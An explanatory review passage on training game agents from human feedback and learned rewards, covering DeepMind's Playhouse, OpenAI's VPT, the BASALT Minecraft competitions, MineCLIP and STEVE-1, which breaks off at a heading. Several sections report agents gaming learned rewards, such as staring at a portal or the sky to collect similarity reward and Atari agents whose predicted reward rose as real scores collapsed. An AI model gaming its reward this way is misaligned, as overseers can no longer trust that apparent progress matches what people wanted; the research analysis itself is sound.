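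The arithmetic also works only if the utility returns to 0 when the duck is back on the floor. The network computes utility from the whole episode so far, and it might wrongly give a little more credit each time the agent picks up the duck. The agent could then gain reward by repeatedly dropping the duck and picking it up. Subtracting utilities removes one easy way to hack the reward, but it can't correct errors in the utility.

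The team compared this design with a network that predicted the raters' marks directly and gave the agent a reward of 1, −1 or 0. Reinforcement learning with that network improved on cloning but did significantly worse than reinforcement learning with the inter-temporal model. The team doesn't explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that rewards for predicted marks aren't guaranteed to cancel out when the agent undoes its own work.

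### Training with replayed setters

Reinforcement learning needs more attempts than a live person can supply instructions for. Abramson and colleagues therefore used setter-replay, a technique from the 2020 work that rebuilds the house and objects from a recorded episode and replays the setter's movements and words step by step. The agent acts freely as the solver, and the reward model scores what it does. The instructions come from real people, but the replayed setter cannot respond to the agent.

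The agent started from the cloned weights. Every training batch then combined reinforcement learning on replayed episodes with more cloning on recordings of people. The continued cloning kept the agent near human play, largely serving the purpose that a KL penalty serves in language models. The team needed a KL penalty only for the part of the policy that decides when to speak.

During training, the reward model's total score for the agent rose steadily, and by about as much on held-out episodes as on those used for training, so the agent was not just memorising particular instructions. But this doesn't show that it was doing what setters wanted, since in some Atari games predicted reward had kept rising while the real score collapsed. The main agent's reward model also received no new marks during reinforcement learning. Only human judgements of the new agent could show whether it had improved.

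### The Standardised Test Suite

Testing with live people is slow. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports an average of about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent, or more than 180 hours of play. Results also vary with what people ask the agent to do. People tend to give easier instructions to less capable agents, which narrows the measured gap between weak and strong agents.

The team had two measures that took less effort, the prediction score on held-out recordings and a set of scripted probes. In each probe, a program gives an instruction such as "Put the X near the Y" and a coded rule checks the result. In 2022 the team added the Standardised Test Suite, which tests every agent on the same recorded situations and has people judge the results.

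For each scenario, the simulator replays a recorded episode up to a chosen moment, often just after the setter gives an instruction. During the replay, the agent receives the recorded images and words but must take the recorded actions. The agent then takes control for a fixed time. Raters watch a video of what it does and mark the first success or failure. The original suite had 160 scenarios, and each agent attempted every scenario ten times to average out luck.

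The team compared each measure's ranking of the agents with the ranking from live human judgements. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

| Measure | Rank correlation with live judgements |
|---|---|
| Prediction score on held-out recordings | 0.46 |
| Scripted probes | 0.64 |
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 |

The suite also took less than a sixth of the human hours. The correlations come from variants of one agent design in one environment, so they are weak evidence of how well such a suite would rank very different agents.

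On the original suite, the average human annotator scored about 73%, while experts came close to 100%. Some people were clumsy with the controls or misread the instruction, and some raters failed other people's attempts for minor faults. An agent that beats the average human may therefore still fall well short of a practised player.

### Did feedback make the agent follow instructions better?

The agent trained with feedback did better than the cloning-only agent on all three kinds of test. The clearest gain on the scripted probes was in placing one object next to another. The cloning-only agent had stopped improving at this task after about 700,000 updates, and adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate.

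For the human-rated test, Abramson and colleagues built a new suite of 162 scenarios from episodes in which setters had tried to challenge the agent. The instructions include "Form a triangle with white objects near to white furniture in the living room" and "Eat two fruits which are in pantry room", although the agent has no action for eating. Raters scored the agent trained with feedback significantly higher than the clone, and it finished tasks sooner. With 71 million parameters, it also beat a cloned agent with 165 million.

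The live test came closest to measuring intent, because the person who gave an instruction (the setter) also decided whether the agent had followed it. Setters judged 89% of the agent's interactions successful, significantly more than for the cloned agent. The paper reports this as 93% of human performance in some places and 92% in others, which implies a human success rate of about 96% or 97%.

These results are good evidence that the feedback improved instruction following in the Playhouse. The same team built the agent, wrote the raters' guide and ran the tests, but the setters in the live test could ask for what they wanted and judged the agent without using the reward model.

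### Agents trained on coded rewards

Abramson and colleagues also trained an agent by reinforcement learning on the coded rewards from the six scripted probes. It did well on the probes but scored poorly when people judged it on the 162 scenarios, so a designer who looked only at the probes would have picked the wrong agent.

It is hard to write a coded rule for a request such as "Put the ball close to the box", an example from DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022). The ball is closest when it is inside the box, but the speaker probably wants it next to the box. DeepMind's 2021 work had already found that a rule for colour questions could miss valid answers such as "cyan" or "sky blue", and that correcting the rule for counting could change an agent's score by up to 30%.

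However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward's quality from the effect of more varied training. The agent with coded rewards practised six kinds of instruction in artificial language, while the agent with the learned reward model practised thousands of instructions written by people. The team suspects that the first agent failed because it couldn't generalise to that variety. The result shows that six coded tasks were a poor substitute for open-ended instructions, but not which kind of reward would work better on a task where somebody can write an accurate rule.

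### Larger models and repeated rounds

The team repeated the comparison with networks of 5, 18, 71 and 165 million parameters. At every size the agent trained with feedback outperformed the clone, and larger agents did better than smaller ones. The reward model grew along with the agent, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a more capable policy from that of a more accurate reward model.

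A final experiment tested whether another round of feedback would improve a single skill, building towers. Setters asked the cloned agent to build towers in 55,000 episodes, varying details such as which objects to use or where to build. Raters marked these episodes, and the team trained a reward model on them and used it to train a first agent. That agent then played another 66,000 episodes with people. The team added the marks from these episodes to the old ones, updated the reward model and trained a second agent, starting again from the clone.

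Each round produced an agent that was better at building towers, and the second agent scored higher than people on a test suite made for the task. This fits the Atari evidence that fresh labels help. The experiment has no control in which the team collected the same number of extra episodes from the original clone, so part of the second gain may come from having more than twice as much data.

### Limits of the method

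Feedback helped less with answering questions than with moving and handling objects. The team does not explain the difference. Building a tower involves several visible steps the agent can learn from, such as finding a block, lifting it and placing it on another. An answer is usually one short utterance that is right or wrong, so marking progress may help less.

Setter-replay limits what the agent can learn about conversation. Raters gave positive marks to useful clarifying questions, but the replayed setter cannot answer one unless the recording contains a suitable reply. The team tried replacing the recordings with a cloned setter that produces its own instructions. Solvers trained this way did as well as those trained with setter-replay in live tests and on the easier, original scenarios, but worse on the 162 difficult ones. This suggests that the cloned setter did not yet match the range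 or difficulty of real people's requests.

The test suite has a similar weakness. In its original form, the setter stands still and says nothing once the agent takes over, so the suite cannot test dialogue or tasks in which the setter must accept an object. Yet in several of the 162 scenarios, the instruction is to hand something over. If the setter stood still in those scenarios too, raters could judge only whether the agent had brought the object close enough.

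Short-sighted judgements are a more serious problem for an instructable agent. Raters mark visible progress, and the loss weights every mark equally. If a setter asks for a ball at the bottom of a full box, the agent has to empty the box, but a rater who hasn't thought ahead may mark each removed toy as a mistake. Abramson and colleagues warn that their agent might then avoid such steps even when they are the only way to reach the goal. Judging whole episodes would prevent this error but give the agent far less feedback.

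The marks may also be inconsistent. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected real-time feedback from 50 people on agents in three game tasks, and found that nearly identical stretches of play received very different scores at different moments. The Playhouse raters had an easier job, since they could rewind and chose which moments to mark. But an episode had only 1.2 raters on average, so most episodes had no second rater to correct a careless mark.

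At five minutes each, the 364,690 marked episodes amount to about 30,000 hours of play, not counting the raters' time. If the tower episodes were also five minutes long, that skill alone took about 10,000 hours. Few game studios could afford this much human work for each new game. Outsiders could not easily repeat the experiments because the team did not release the environment, the data or the rating tools. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) later extended DeepMind's work on instructable agents to commercial games, while still using research environments.

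## Minecraft tasks that only people can judge, 2021–2023

Minecraft players gather materials, make tools and build things out of blocks, and they choose their own goals. People have uploaded hundreds of thousands of hours of Minecraft video, so there is plenty of recorded play to train on. Many tasks in the game, such as building a house that suits its village, are easier for a person to judge than for a program. OpenAI used the videos to train a large base agent to imitate human play, then improved it with a reward function written in code. Around the same time, researchers from several universities and companies ran two competitions on tasks with no reward function, in which people decided which agent had done better.

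### Cloning 70,000 hours of online video

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to play Minecraft and recorded their keyboard and mouse input. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers the player's actions from video. This is easier than predicting the player's next action, as a policy does, because the model's input also includes the frames that follow the action. If the inventory opens in the next frame, the player must have pressed the inventory key, and the model can infer this without information about the player's reasons. It predicted keypresses with 90.6% accuracy on recordings not used in training.

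The team found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video on the web, filtered out segments with overlays or other game modes, and used the model to label the remaining 70,000 hours, approximately. Training a base agent with half a billion parameters to imitate this play took about nine days on 720 GPUs. The agent receives images of 128 by 128 pixels and chooses keys and mouse movements 20 times a second, including those for dragging items around Minecraft's menus. In a smaller test, labels from a model trained on only 100 hours of contractor play, which cost about $2,000, were nearly as useful as labels from the model trained on the full contractor dataset.

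Even plain cloning required some editing of the data. People press nothing in about 35% of frames, but early clones often pressed nothing in more than 95%, so the team removed idle frames from the training data.

The base agent could chop down trees, swim, hunt and make a crafting table, the workbench that most other items require. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the contractors made 5.44. After further cloning on 420 hours of contractors building simple houses, it could also make wooden and stone tools. Its only input was the screen, so people could not tell it what to do. STEVE-1, a later agent built on VPT, could follow text instructions.

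### A coded reward for diamond pickaxes

Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new world. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes. The player first gathers wood to make a wooden pickaxe, uses it to mine cobblestone for a stone pickaxe, and uses that to mine iron ore. The player then smelts the ore in a furnace to make an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamonds.

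The coded reward gave the agent points for each item along the way. Each log was worth 1/8 of a point, up to eight logs, while a wooden pickaxe was worth 1 point, an iron pickaxe 4 and a diamond pickaxe 8. Limits on common items stopped the agent from scoring highly just by making planks. The reward could still encourage a bad strategy. After making a wooden pickaxe, the agent can get points for cobblestone fastest by digging straight down, but this leaves behind the crafting table it needs to make a stone pickaxe.

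Results depended heavily on where training started:

| Policy at the start of reinforcement learning | What the agent learned to obtain |
|---|---|
| Random | Almost nothing |
| Base agent | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| Base agent after further cloning on videos of early play | Iron pickaxes, diamonds and occasionally a diamond pickaxe |
| The same, without the KL penalty | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

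The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of attempts, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The figures for people pursuing the same goal were 57%, 15% and 12%. The agent was therefore at least as good as people at finding diamonds, but it went on to make the pickaxe only about one time in eight, whereas people usually did.

Training took six days on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs, and the agent played about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, or roughly 27 years of Minecraft. A program had to check the reward, because no group of human judges could have watched that much play.

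### What the KL penalty protected

The KL penalty was needed here mainly to keep the agent from forgetting skills it already had. In language models, the penalty partly guards against errors in a learned reward model, but here the program counted items exactly. Early in training, the agent earns points only for simple items such as logs and planks. It is not yet rewarded for using a furnace, so training can erase that skill long before the agent has any iron to smelt.

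Baker and colleagues penalised the new policy $\pi_\theta$ for moving away from the frozen pretrained policy $\pi_{pt}$:

$$\rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{pt}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \rho \sum_a \pi_{pt}(a)\log\frac{\pi_{pt}(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}$$

The penalty puts the pretrained policy first, the reverse of the order in the language-model objective. This order penalizes the loss of rare skills more heavily. Suppose the pretrained policy opens a furnace 1% of the time in some situation and training cuts this to 0.01%. Before weighting by $\rho$, the penalty is about 0.036, against 0.0095 with the other order. As the probability falls towards zero, this penalty grows without limit, while the penalty with the other order levels off at about 0.01.

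The weight $\rho$ started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each round of training, reaching roughly 0.027 after about 4,000 rounds. The agent thus stayed close to human play while learning the early steps and had more freedom later.

Without the penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes, and the agent obtained only the four items that it could already get before reinforcement learning. This run also used a lower learning rate, because at the usual rate the agent did not learn to collect logs. The team chose the best of five rates for this run, so the lower rate did not put it at an unfair disadvantage. Each version had only one training run, so the size of the effect could differ if the experiment were repeated. The result is still good evidence that a cloned agent can lose skills it will need later, even when the reward is correct.

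### Four tasks described in words

A program can check whether the inventory contains a diamond pickaxe, but checking whether a new house matches its village is much harder. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) proposed a contest on tasks of the harder kind, in which teams could use any type of feedback from people who know Minecraft. BASALT stands for "Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks". The organisers gave each team recordings of people doing the tasks, but no reward function.

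| Task | What the agent had to do | Time limit in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | Find a cave without digging down from the surface, and end the attempt inside it | 3 minutes |
| Make a waterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall, then move to a good spot and take a picture of it | 5 minutes |
| Build an animal pen | Fence in at least two animals of one kind next to a village house, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
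| Build a village house | Build a house in the village's style and in a suitable place, without harming the village, then show it off | 12 minutes |

Each description mixes requirements that a program could check, such as the number of animals in a pen, with requirements it could not, such as "beautiful" and "suitable", which depend on the viewer.

The organisers ran every agent in the same set of worlds. A judge read the task description, watched videos of two agents starting from the same place, and chose the better one or called a draw. The shared start avoids a problem DeepMind had described in the Playhouse, where recorded episodes differed too much to compare. Intent here means what the judges understood the task description to ask for.

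### How verdicts become TrueSkill ratings

To turn these verdicts into a ranking, the organisers used TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft researchers published in 2006 for matching players in online games. It describes an agent's skill with two numbers, a best estimate $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$. When a winner $w$ beats a loser $l$, and leaving draws aside, the estimates change as follows:

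$$\mu_w \leftarrow \mu_w + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{c}\,v(t), \qquad \mu_l \leftarrow \mu_l - \frac{\sigma_l^2}{c}\,v(t)$$

$$t = \frac{\mu_w - \mu_l}{c}, \qquad c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_w^2 + \sigma_l^2$$

The constant $\beta$ describes how much an agent's performance varies between attempts. The function $v(t)$ measures how surprising a win is. It equals the normal density at $t$ divided by the cumulative probability up to $t$. Its value is about 0.8 when the two agents had equal ratings, about 0.29 when a favourite with $t = 1$ wins, and about 1.5 when an underdog with $t = -1$ wins.

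With TrueSkill's usual settings, a new agent starts with a skill estimate of $\mu = 25$ and an uncertainty of $\sigma = 8.33$, and $\beta$ is 4.17. Suppose it beats an agent whose estimate is also 25 but whose uncertainty is only 1, because judges have already seen it many times. Then $c$ is about 10.3. The new agent's estimate rises by 5.4 to 30.4, and its uncertainty falls to 6.3. The established agent's estimate falls by less than 0.1. A draw between agents with different ratings would move their estimates closer together.

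To calculate the final scores, the organisers subtracted the average rating on each task from each agent's rating, divided by the spread of the ratings, and averaged the results across the four tasks. They never divided by less than 1, so that tiny differences would not look large on a task where every agent behaved alike. A score near 0 therefore means that an agent was about as good as the average agent in that comparison. An agent that always fails could get this score if most of the others fail too, and scores from different years are not comparable.

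### Hand-written rules win in 2021

Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks in 2021. The top three scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, while the organisers' cloning baseline scored −0.21, according to *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The top three scores were close enough that another round of judging might have changed their order. No team made much progress on the village house task.

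The winning team, KAIROS, split each task into steps. People labelled 81,888 images to train a network that recognised things such as caves, animals and open ground. A hand-written program used the network's output to choose the next step. Most steps were fixed sequences of actions, but the team used a policy cloned from the recordings for moving around the world.

Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks in Minecraft*, tested how much each part of this design contributed. Seven people made 268 comparisons between the full agent, a version that explored at random instead of using cloned movement, a purely cloned agent and recordings of people. These are TrueSkill ratings averaged over the four tasks, with uncertainties between 1.4 and 2.1:

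| Agent | Did the task best | Most human-like |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 20.3 | 20.1 |
| Hand-written steps, random exploration | 24.2 | 26.0 |
| Hand-written steps, cloned movement | 25.5 | 26.9 |
| Human recordings | 32.6 | 36.4 |

The hand-written steps made a clear difference. Cloned movement raised ratings slightly on average, but the gain is within the uncertainty, and the version without it rated higher on the village house. The judges also found the agents with hand-written steps more human-like than the one trained only to imitate people. Goecks and colleagues attribute this to the clone getting stuck in water and behind obstacles, which the full agent had a rule for escaping.

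The second-placed team, Obsidian, relied on imitation alone. Its method, IQ-Learn, let the agent practise in the game while still learning from the recordings. Its network also had a memory, which helped the agent stay near a finished waterfall and end the attempt there instead of wandering off.

The third-place team, NotYourRL, tried the Atari method of training an agent on demonstrations and then with a reward model. The team ran out of time to collect human preferences, so it used a program to generate synthetic ones. The program ranked clips of human play above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on every task, but training on its scores did not visibly improve the agent. The team dropped the reward model and entered the version trained only by imitation.

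High accuracy was a poor sign of usefulness here because none of the labels depended on whether a clip showed a good pen or waterfall. A network could get most labels right by recognising human movement. Shah and colleagues think real human feedback would probably have helped, but none of the top teams used any during training.

### The 2022 competition

For the second competition, the organisers gave teams the VPT models and many more recordings, and asked for methods of fine-tuning from human feedback. The number of teams grew from 37 to 63. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports results from 3,049 comparisons by 65 paid online judges who had passed a Minecraft quiz. The table gives average scores for the main entries and the comparison agents.

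| Entry | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two expert players | People playing the game | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp | Hand-written steps, image recognition and a fine-tuned VPT policy for movement | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Copying actions from the most similar recorded moment | 0.13 |
| voggite | Cloning with extra weight on rare actions, plus some hand-written rules | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | Further cloning from VPT | −0.32 |
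| KAIROS | Imitation and reinforcement learning on human preferences | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation, with a reward model as the intended next stage | −0.38 |
| Random agent | Random actions | −1.35 |

GoUp noticed that every task involves walking around, finding the right place or thing, and then doing something there. Its members labelled about 26,000 images to train networks to detect caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. They wrote fixed sequences of actions for the rest, including separate ones for the pillars, walls and doors of a house. GoUp scored 1.11 on the house-building task, and the next-best listed team scored 0.04.

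UniTeam used VPT to find similar situations in the recordings instead of choosing actions directly. Its agent converted the current images into a vector, looked for the closest match and copied what the person did next. It searched again when the two situations differed too much, or after 128 steps. This was the best entry at finding caves. Voggite's method was closer to ordinary cloning. Its members noticed that a few rare actions mark a change in what the agent should do next. After pouring out a bucket of water, for example, the agent should climb down and look for a view. They gave rare actions more weight in training and wrote rules that changed the agent's behaviour after them.

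KAIROS took a very different approach from its winning 2021 entry. During training, people compared videos of the agent, and a reward model built on VPT learned from their choices using the Bradley–Terry formula. The agent then learned from both the reward model and the recordings, with a KL penalty on large changes between rounds of training. KABasalt aimed to train its agent first by imitation and then with a reward model learned from preferences, but its main contribution was software that connected VPT to existing training tools.

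The two preference-based teams came ninth and eleventh of the eleven teams on the published leaderboard, just below the cloning baseline. KAIROS scored slightly higher than the baseline on caves and houses and slightly lower on waterfalls and pens. These gaps are too small to show whether preferences helped or hurt. The gap between people and every agent is large on all four tasks.

### What BEDD made measurable

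An overall rating does not explain why an agent lost, but the judges in 2022 also answered more specific questions, such as whether each player had made a waterfall and which had chosen the better spot for it. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) published these answers in *BEDD*, along with the videos and the judges' written reasons. The dataset contains 27,905 comparisons, covering 13 teams, the cloning baseline, the random agent and two human experts, and 361 hours of recordings of people doing the tasks.

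The detailed answers show that GoUp made waterfalls almost as reliably as people did but chose worse locations and took worse pictures. It also searched sensibly for caves, so its weakness may have been recognising a cave once it reached one. No agent beat the human players on any question.

Judging agents by a single question can be misleading. An agent that takes random actions does well on the question about harm to the village, because it rarely achieves enough to damage anything. Training only against harm could therefore produce an agent that does nothing, much as the Atari annotators who penalised deaths produced a passive explorer.

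BEDD's count of successful human recordings has a similar weakness. It counts a recording as successful if the player ended it deliberately instead of dying or running out of time, which gives a success rate of 95%. But one player ended the cave task in under two seconds, probably by accident, while in 67 other recordings the player found a cave and kept exploring. Milani and colleagues list such cases so that others can remove them.

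With the published videos, a researcher can compare a new agent against the existing ones without rerunning the whole competition, but people still have to judge the new videos. The original judging took 273 hours and cost $14,849, or almost $5 for each usable comparison. Milani and colleagues therefore suggest using the data to develop automatic judges. The data is limited for that purpose. Of the 3,049 overall verdicts, 1,135 were draws, which leaves 411 to 521 clear choices for each task.

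### Preferences against cloning and hand-written rules

Cloning combined with hand-written steps worked better under the competitions' rules than anything trained on human preferences. This result is useful to a studio with a few fixed tasks and a small budget, but it is weaker evidence of how good preference training could be.

The budget for human feedback and computing was tiny. The organisers retrained the leading agents with at most ten hours of feedback and four days on a single older GPU, for all four tasks together. The 2022 judges took about five minutes over each comparison, so ten hours would allow about 120 comparisons, or 30 per task. Comparing short clips on a single question would be quicker, but the first Atari experiments had used 5,500 comparisons for each game. VPT's reinforcement learning had also needed far more computing power, even with an exact reward and a single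 goal.

Nobody tested the effect of the preferences separately. KAIROS changed the imitation method, the reward and the training procedure at once, and the retrospective reports no version of its agent trained without the preferences. A fair test would start two agents from the same VPT policy, spend the same number of human hours on preferences for one and new recordings for the other, and have the same people judge both.

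Hand-written steps were surprisingly successful, given that the organisers had picked tasks for which nobody could easily write a reward. A rule that recognises any good house is much harder to write than a list of actions that builds one acceptable house, and GoUp needed only the list. Its members decided what the house should look like and wrote their own understanding of the task description directly into the code. The drawback is that this work covers only that task. For a bridge, somebody would have to write new steps and perhaps label new images, while a team with a working preference method could keep the method and ask for new judgements.

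*DIP-RL* (2023) returned to getting preferences from recordings, training a reward model on automatic comparisons between human play and the agent's. In tree chopping, the most logs the agent collected in an episode matched the most that people collected. This result is more encouraging than NotYourRL's, but a program can easily count logs, and an agent's best episode is weak evidence of how reliably it does the task.

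## Rewards and instructions from video–text matching in Minecraft, 2022–2023

The BASALT organisers had to pay people to judge their Minecraft agents. Many people talk while they play, often describing what is on the screen, so YouTube videos were a much cheaper but weaker source of human judgement. Researchers from NVIDIA and several universities used this commentary to train MineCLIP, a model that scores how well a clip matches a sentence, then used the score to reward agents. A team in Toronto later combined MineCLIP with VPT, OpenAI's base agent, to make STEVE-1, an agent that takes short instructions.

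### How MineCLIP matches words with play

For *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) collected more than 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos, or 33 years of footage. From these they sampled 640,000 clips of 8 to 16 seconds in which the narrator mentioned something from the game, and paired each clip with the words spoken at that point. They then used the pairs to continue training CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions.

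One part of MineCLIP turns 16 frames of video into a vector $v$, and another turns a text into a vector $t$. Training is contrastive, which means that the model has to pick out the right text for each clip from all the texts in the same batch, and the right clip for each text. For clip $i$ the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log P_i, \qquad P_i = \frac{e^{v_i \cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_i \cdot t_j/\tau}}$$

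where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the model distinguishes between similar scores. Suppose the clip has a similarity of 0.3 with its own text and 0.2 with three others, and $\tau$ is 0.05. Then $P$ is about 0.71 and the loss about 0.34.

The video–text matching model is trained without labels for how well the player did. A narrator may say "cow" while milking one, walking past one or explaining what cows are good for, and the model learns to associate all three clips with cows.

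### From similarity to reward

To reward an agent for milking a cow, Fan and colleagues gave MineCLIP the prompt "milk a cow" along with wrong prompts such as "shear a sheep". At each step the model calculates the probability $P_t$ that the agent's latest 16 frames match the right prompt. The reward, which they call Direct, is

$$r_t = \max\left(P_t - \frac{1}{N},\ 0\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts. With four prompts, a probability of 0.71 earns 0.46, and anything at or below the chance level of 0.25 earns nothing. Subtracting the chance level turned out to matter a great deal. Without it, success at hunting cows fell from 83.5% to zero.

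Direct worked badly for things that stand still, such as a portal. The agent learned to stare at the portal from a distance, since every step with the portal in view earned reward. For these tasks, Fan and colleagues used a second formula, Delta, which rewards only the change in probability:

$$r_t = P_t - P_{t-1}$$

If an agent just stares for 100 steps while the probability stays at 0.71, it receives a total reward of 46 under Direct and zero under Delta. DeepMind's Playhouse reward also used the difference between successive scores, for a similar reason. But agents trained with Delta never succeeded at hunting cows or sheep, so a person still had to choose the right formula for each group of tasks.

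### Results against coded rewards

These agents trained by reinforcement learning with PPO, without first cloning recorded play. From time to time, they also trained to imitate their own best attempts. Besides the screen, they received their position, compass direction and the types of the surrounding blocks.

For eight tasks where the game could detect success, Fan and colleagues added a success bonus to the MineCLIP reward. They compared this with a coded reward that also gave points for steps along the way, such as getting closer to an animal or hitting it. The table gives success rates in percent.

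| Task | MineCLIP and success bonus | Coded reward | Success bonus only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 48.3 | 0.3 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 52.3 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 41.9 | 0.3 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 87.5 | 47.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

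MineCLIP helped far more than the bonus alone. The coded reward did better than MineCLIP on six of the eight tasks and averaged 45% against MineCLIP's 37%. Fan and colleagues call the two competitive because a statistical test found no significant difference between them. That is generous, since a test on eight tasks with three training runs each could easily miss a real difference.

MineCLIP can score how well a video matches any sentence, but an agent still has to train on each task. An agent trained on all 12 tasks in the study was then tested on a new one, hunting pigs, and succeeded in 1.3% of attempts. After further training with the MineCLIP reward for that task, it succeeded in 46%.

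### Agreement with human judges

Four other tasks had no coded check for success: finding a portal, finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying carpet. For these tasks, MineCLIP supplied the whole reward and also classified whether the agent had succeeded, so the reported success rates of 33% to 98% depend on how accurate its classifications were.

Fan and colleagues tested how well MineCLIP could detect success, using 100 attempts at each task that people had labelled successful and 100 they had labelled failed. They averaged MineCLIP's scores over each attempt and counted averages above a threshold as successes. The F1 score, which combines the share of claimed successes that were real with the share of real successes that were found, was between 97 and 100 out of 100. Calling every attempt a success would have given 67.

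Agreement was lower on YouTube clips of more complicated activities. The F1 score was 96 for riding a minecart, 91 for building a fence, 79 for building a farm and 64 for building a house. If half of the house clips were successes, labeling all of them successes would have scored slightly higher. Of these tasks, house building most resembles those in BASALT, and it is where an automatic judge would have saved the most work.

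Even the high scores do not show that MineCLIP could replace the BASALT judges. The test was whether a hole or a carpet was there, while those judges had to decide which of two waterfalls was better. Agreement on a fixed set of attempts is also weak evidence that the score will stay reliable once an agent trains to raise it, as the Atari experiments with frozen reward models had shown. Fan and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem early in training, when the agent jerked the camera around, unlike the smooth human play in the videos, and the reward became much less reliable. They added a penalty for abrupt changes in the agent's choice of actions.

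### When seeing the object is enough

Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, found that MineCLIP gives similarly high rewards whenever the named creature is on the screen, whatever the agent is doing. This matters most in hunting, because the animal runs away when hit and the agent has to chase it. An agent trained to hunt chickens with the original MineCLIP kept looking at the sky and never caught one. Jiang and colleagues blame the reward problem on videos whose narration did not match the picture.

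Their first fix was to clean the data. They transcribed the speech again with a better tool, cut clips at scene changes and kept the half in which words and pictures matched best. Their second fix was a new model, CLIP4MC, trained to give higher scores when the target looks larger, since a cow that looks larger is usually nearer. During training, if the target fills less than a set share of the picture, the program sometimes treats the matching clip as a mismatch, with a probability that rises from zero at the threshold to 50% for a vanishingly small target. The table gives success rates in percent.

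| Hunting task | Original MineCLIP | MineCLIP retrained on cleaned data | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 11.6 | 17.3 | 39.8 |
| Sheep | 28.5 | 33.0 | 45.9 |
| Pig | 1.5 | 14.1 | 30.6 |
| Chicken | 0.0 | 15.3 | 26.1 |

The three models performed much more similarly on milking, shearing and fighting, which do not require a long chase. The original MineCLIP's 11.6% on cows is far below the 83.5% that Fan and colleagues had reported. The two groups used different training methods and prompt wording, so neither figure is strong evidence about the reward model alone.

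Jiang and Lu (2024), in *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, went further and dropped the overall match between clip and sentence from the reward. They modified MineCLIP to estimate which parts of the image show the target, and rewarded the agent for making that area large and central. This reward rose steadily as the agent approached a cow, while MineCLIP's did not. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) uses a simpler fix, rewarding the agent only when MineCLIP's score reaches a new high for the attempt, so staring soon stops earning reward.

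These repairs help an agent reach the right object, but they would do little for a task like "build a beautiful waterfall", where the goal is not to get close to the water.

More recent work has moved towards using general vision-language models, which can reason about images, to compare pictures of the agent's progress. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes similarity rewards as noisy, inconsistent and heavily dependent on how the task is worded. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether MineCLIP could identify which of two observations was closer to the goal. It was correct in only 39% to 56% of cases on four Minecraft tasks, where guessing would give 50%. The comparisons used single images, which probably put MineCLIP at a disadvantage because it is designed for 16-frame inputs. Agents trained with MineCLIP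 as the reward reached success rates of 9% to 31%, against 52% to 95% with reward models trained on a general model's preferences, though each figure is based on only 15 attempts.

### Relabelling play with its outcome

*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) uses MineCLIP's vectors differently. Its goal was to train VPT to follow instructions, as instruction tuning does for language models that only continue text. Instruction tuning normally requires many examples of instructions with good responses, but Minecraft recordings have no instructions attached.

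Outcome relabelling, usually called hindsight relabelling, gets around this by treating whatever a player ended up doing as what they had been asked to do. Suppose a player walks to a tree and breaks off a log after six seconds. A program turns the 16 frames ending at that moment into a MineCLIP vector and attaches it to every step of the six seconds as the latent goal. It then picks a later moment and does the same for the next stretch, so the agent also trains on recordings in which the goal changes partway through. The length of each stretch is random, from 15 to 200 steps, or up to ten seconds.

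Training is ordinary behaviour cloning with the goal $z$ as an extra input. This makes every recording useful, including those of bad play, because a player who falls into a pond by accident still provides an example of how to get into one. The data consisted of 54 million frames, about a month of play. OpenAI's contractors produced 39 million of these frames, and VPT agents produced the rest.

At this point the agent can follow a short video clip but not a sentence. Lifshitz and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network, called the prior, to turn MineCLIP's vector for a text into a plausible vector for a video of the same thing. They wrote descriptions for 2,000 clips of less than a second each, then used a program to find matching clips for those descriptions and for 8,000 more written by a language model. Many of the clips it found showed a player hitting a block without breaking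 it. Given such a clip as a goal, STEVE-1 avoided breaking blocks, so the team shifted the clips eight steps later to show what happened next.

### Classifier-free guidance

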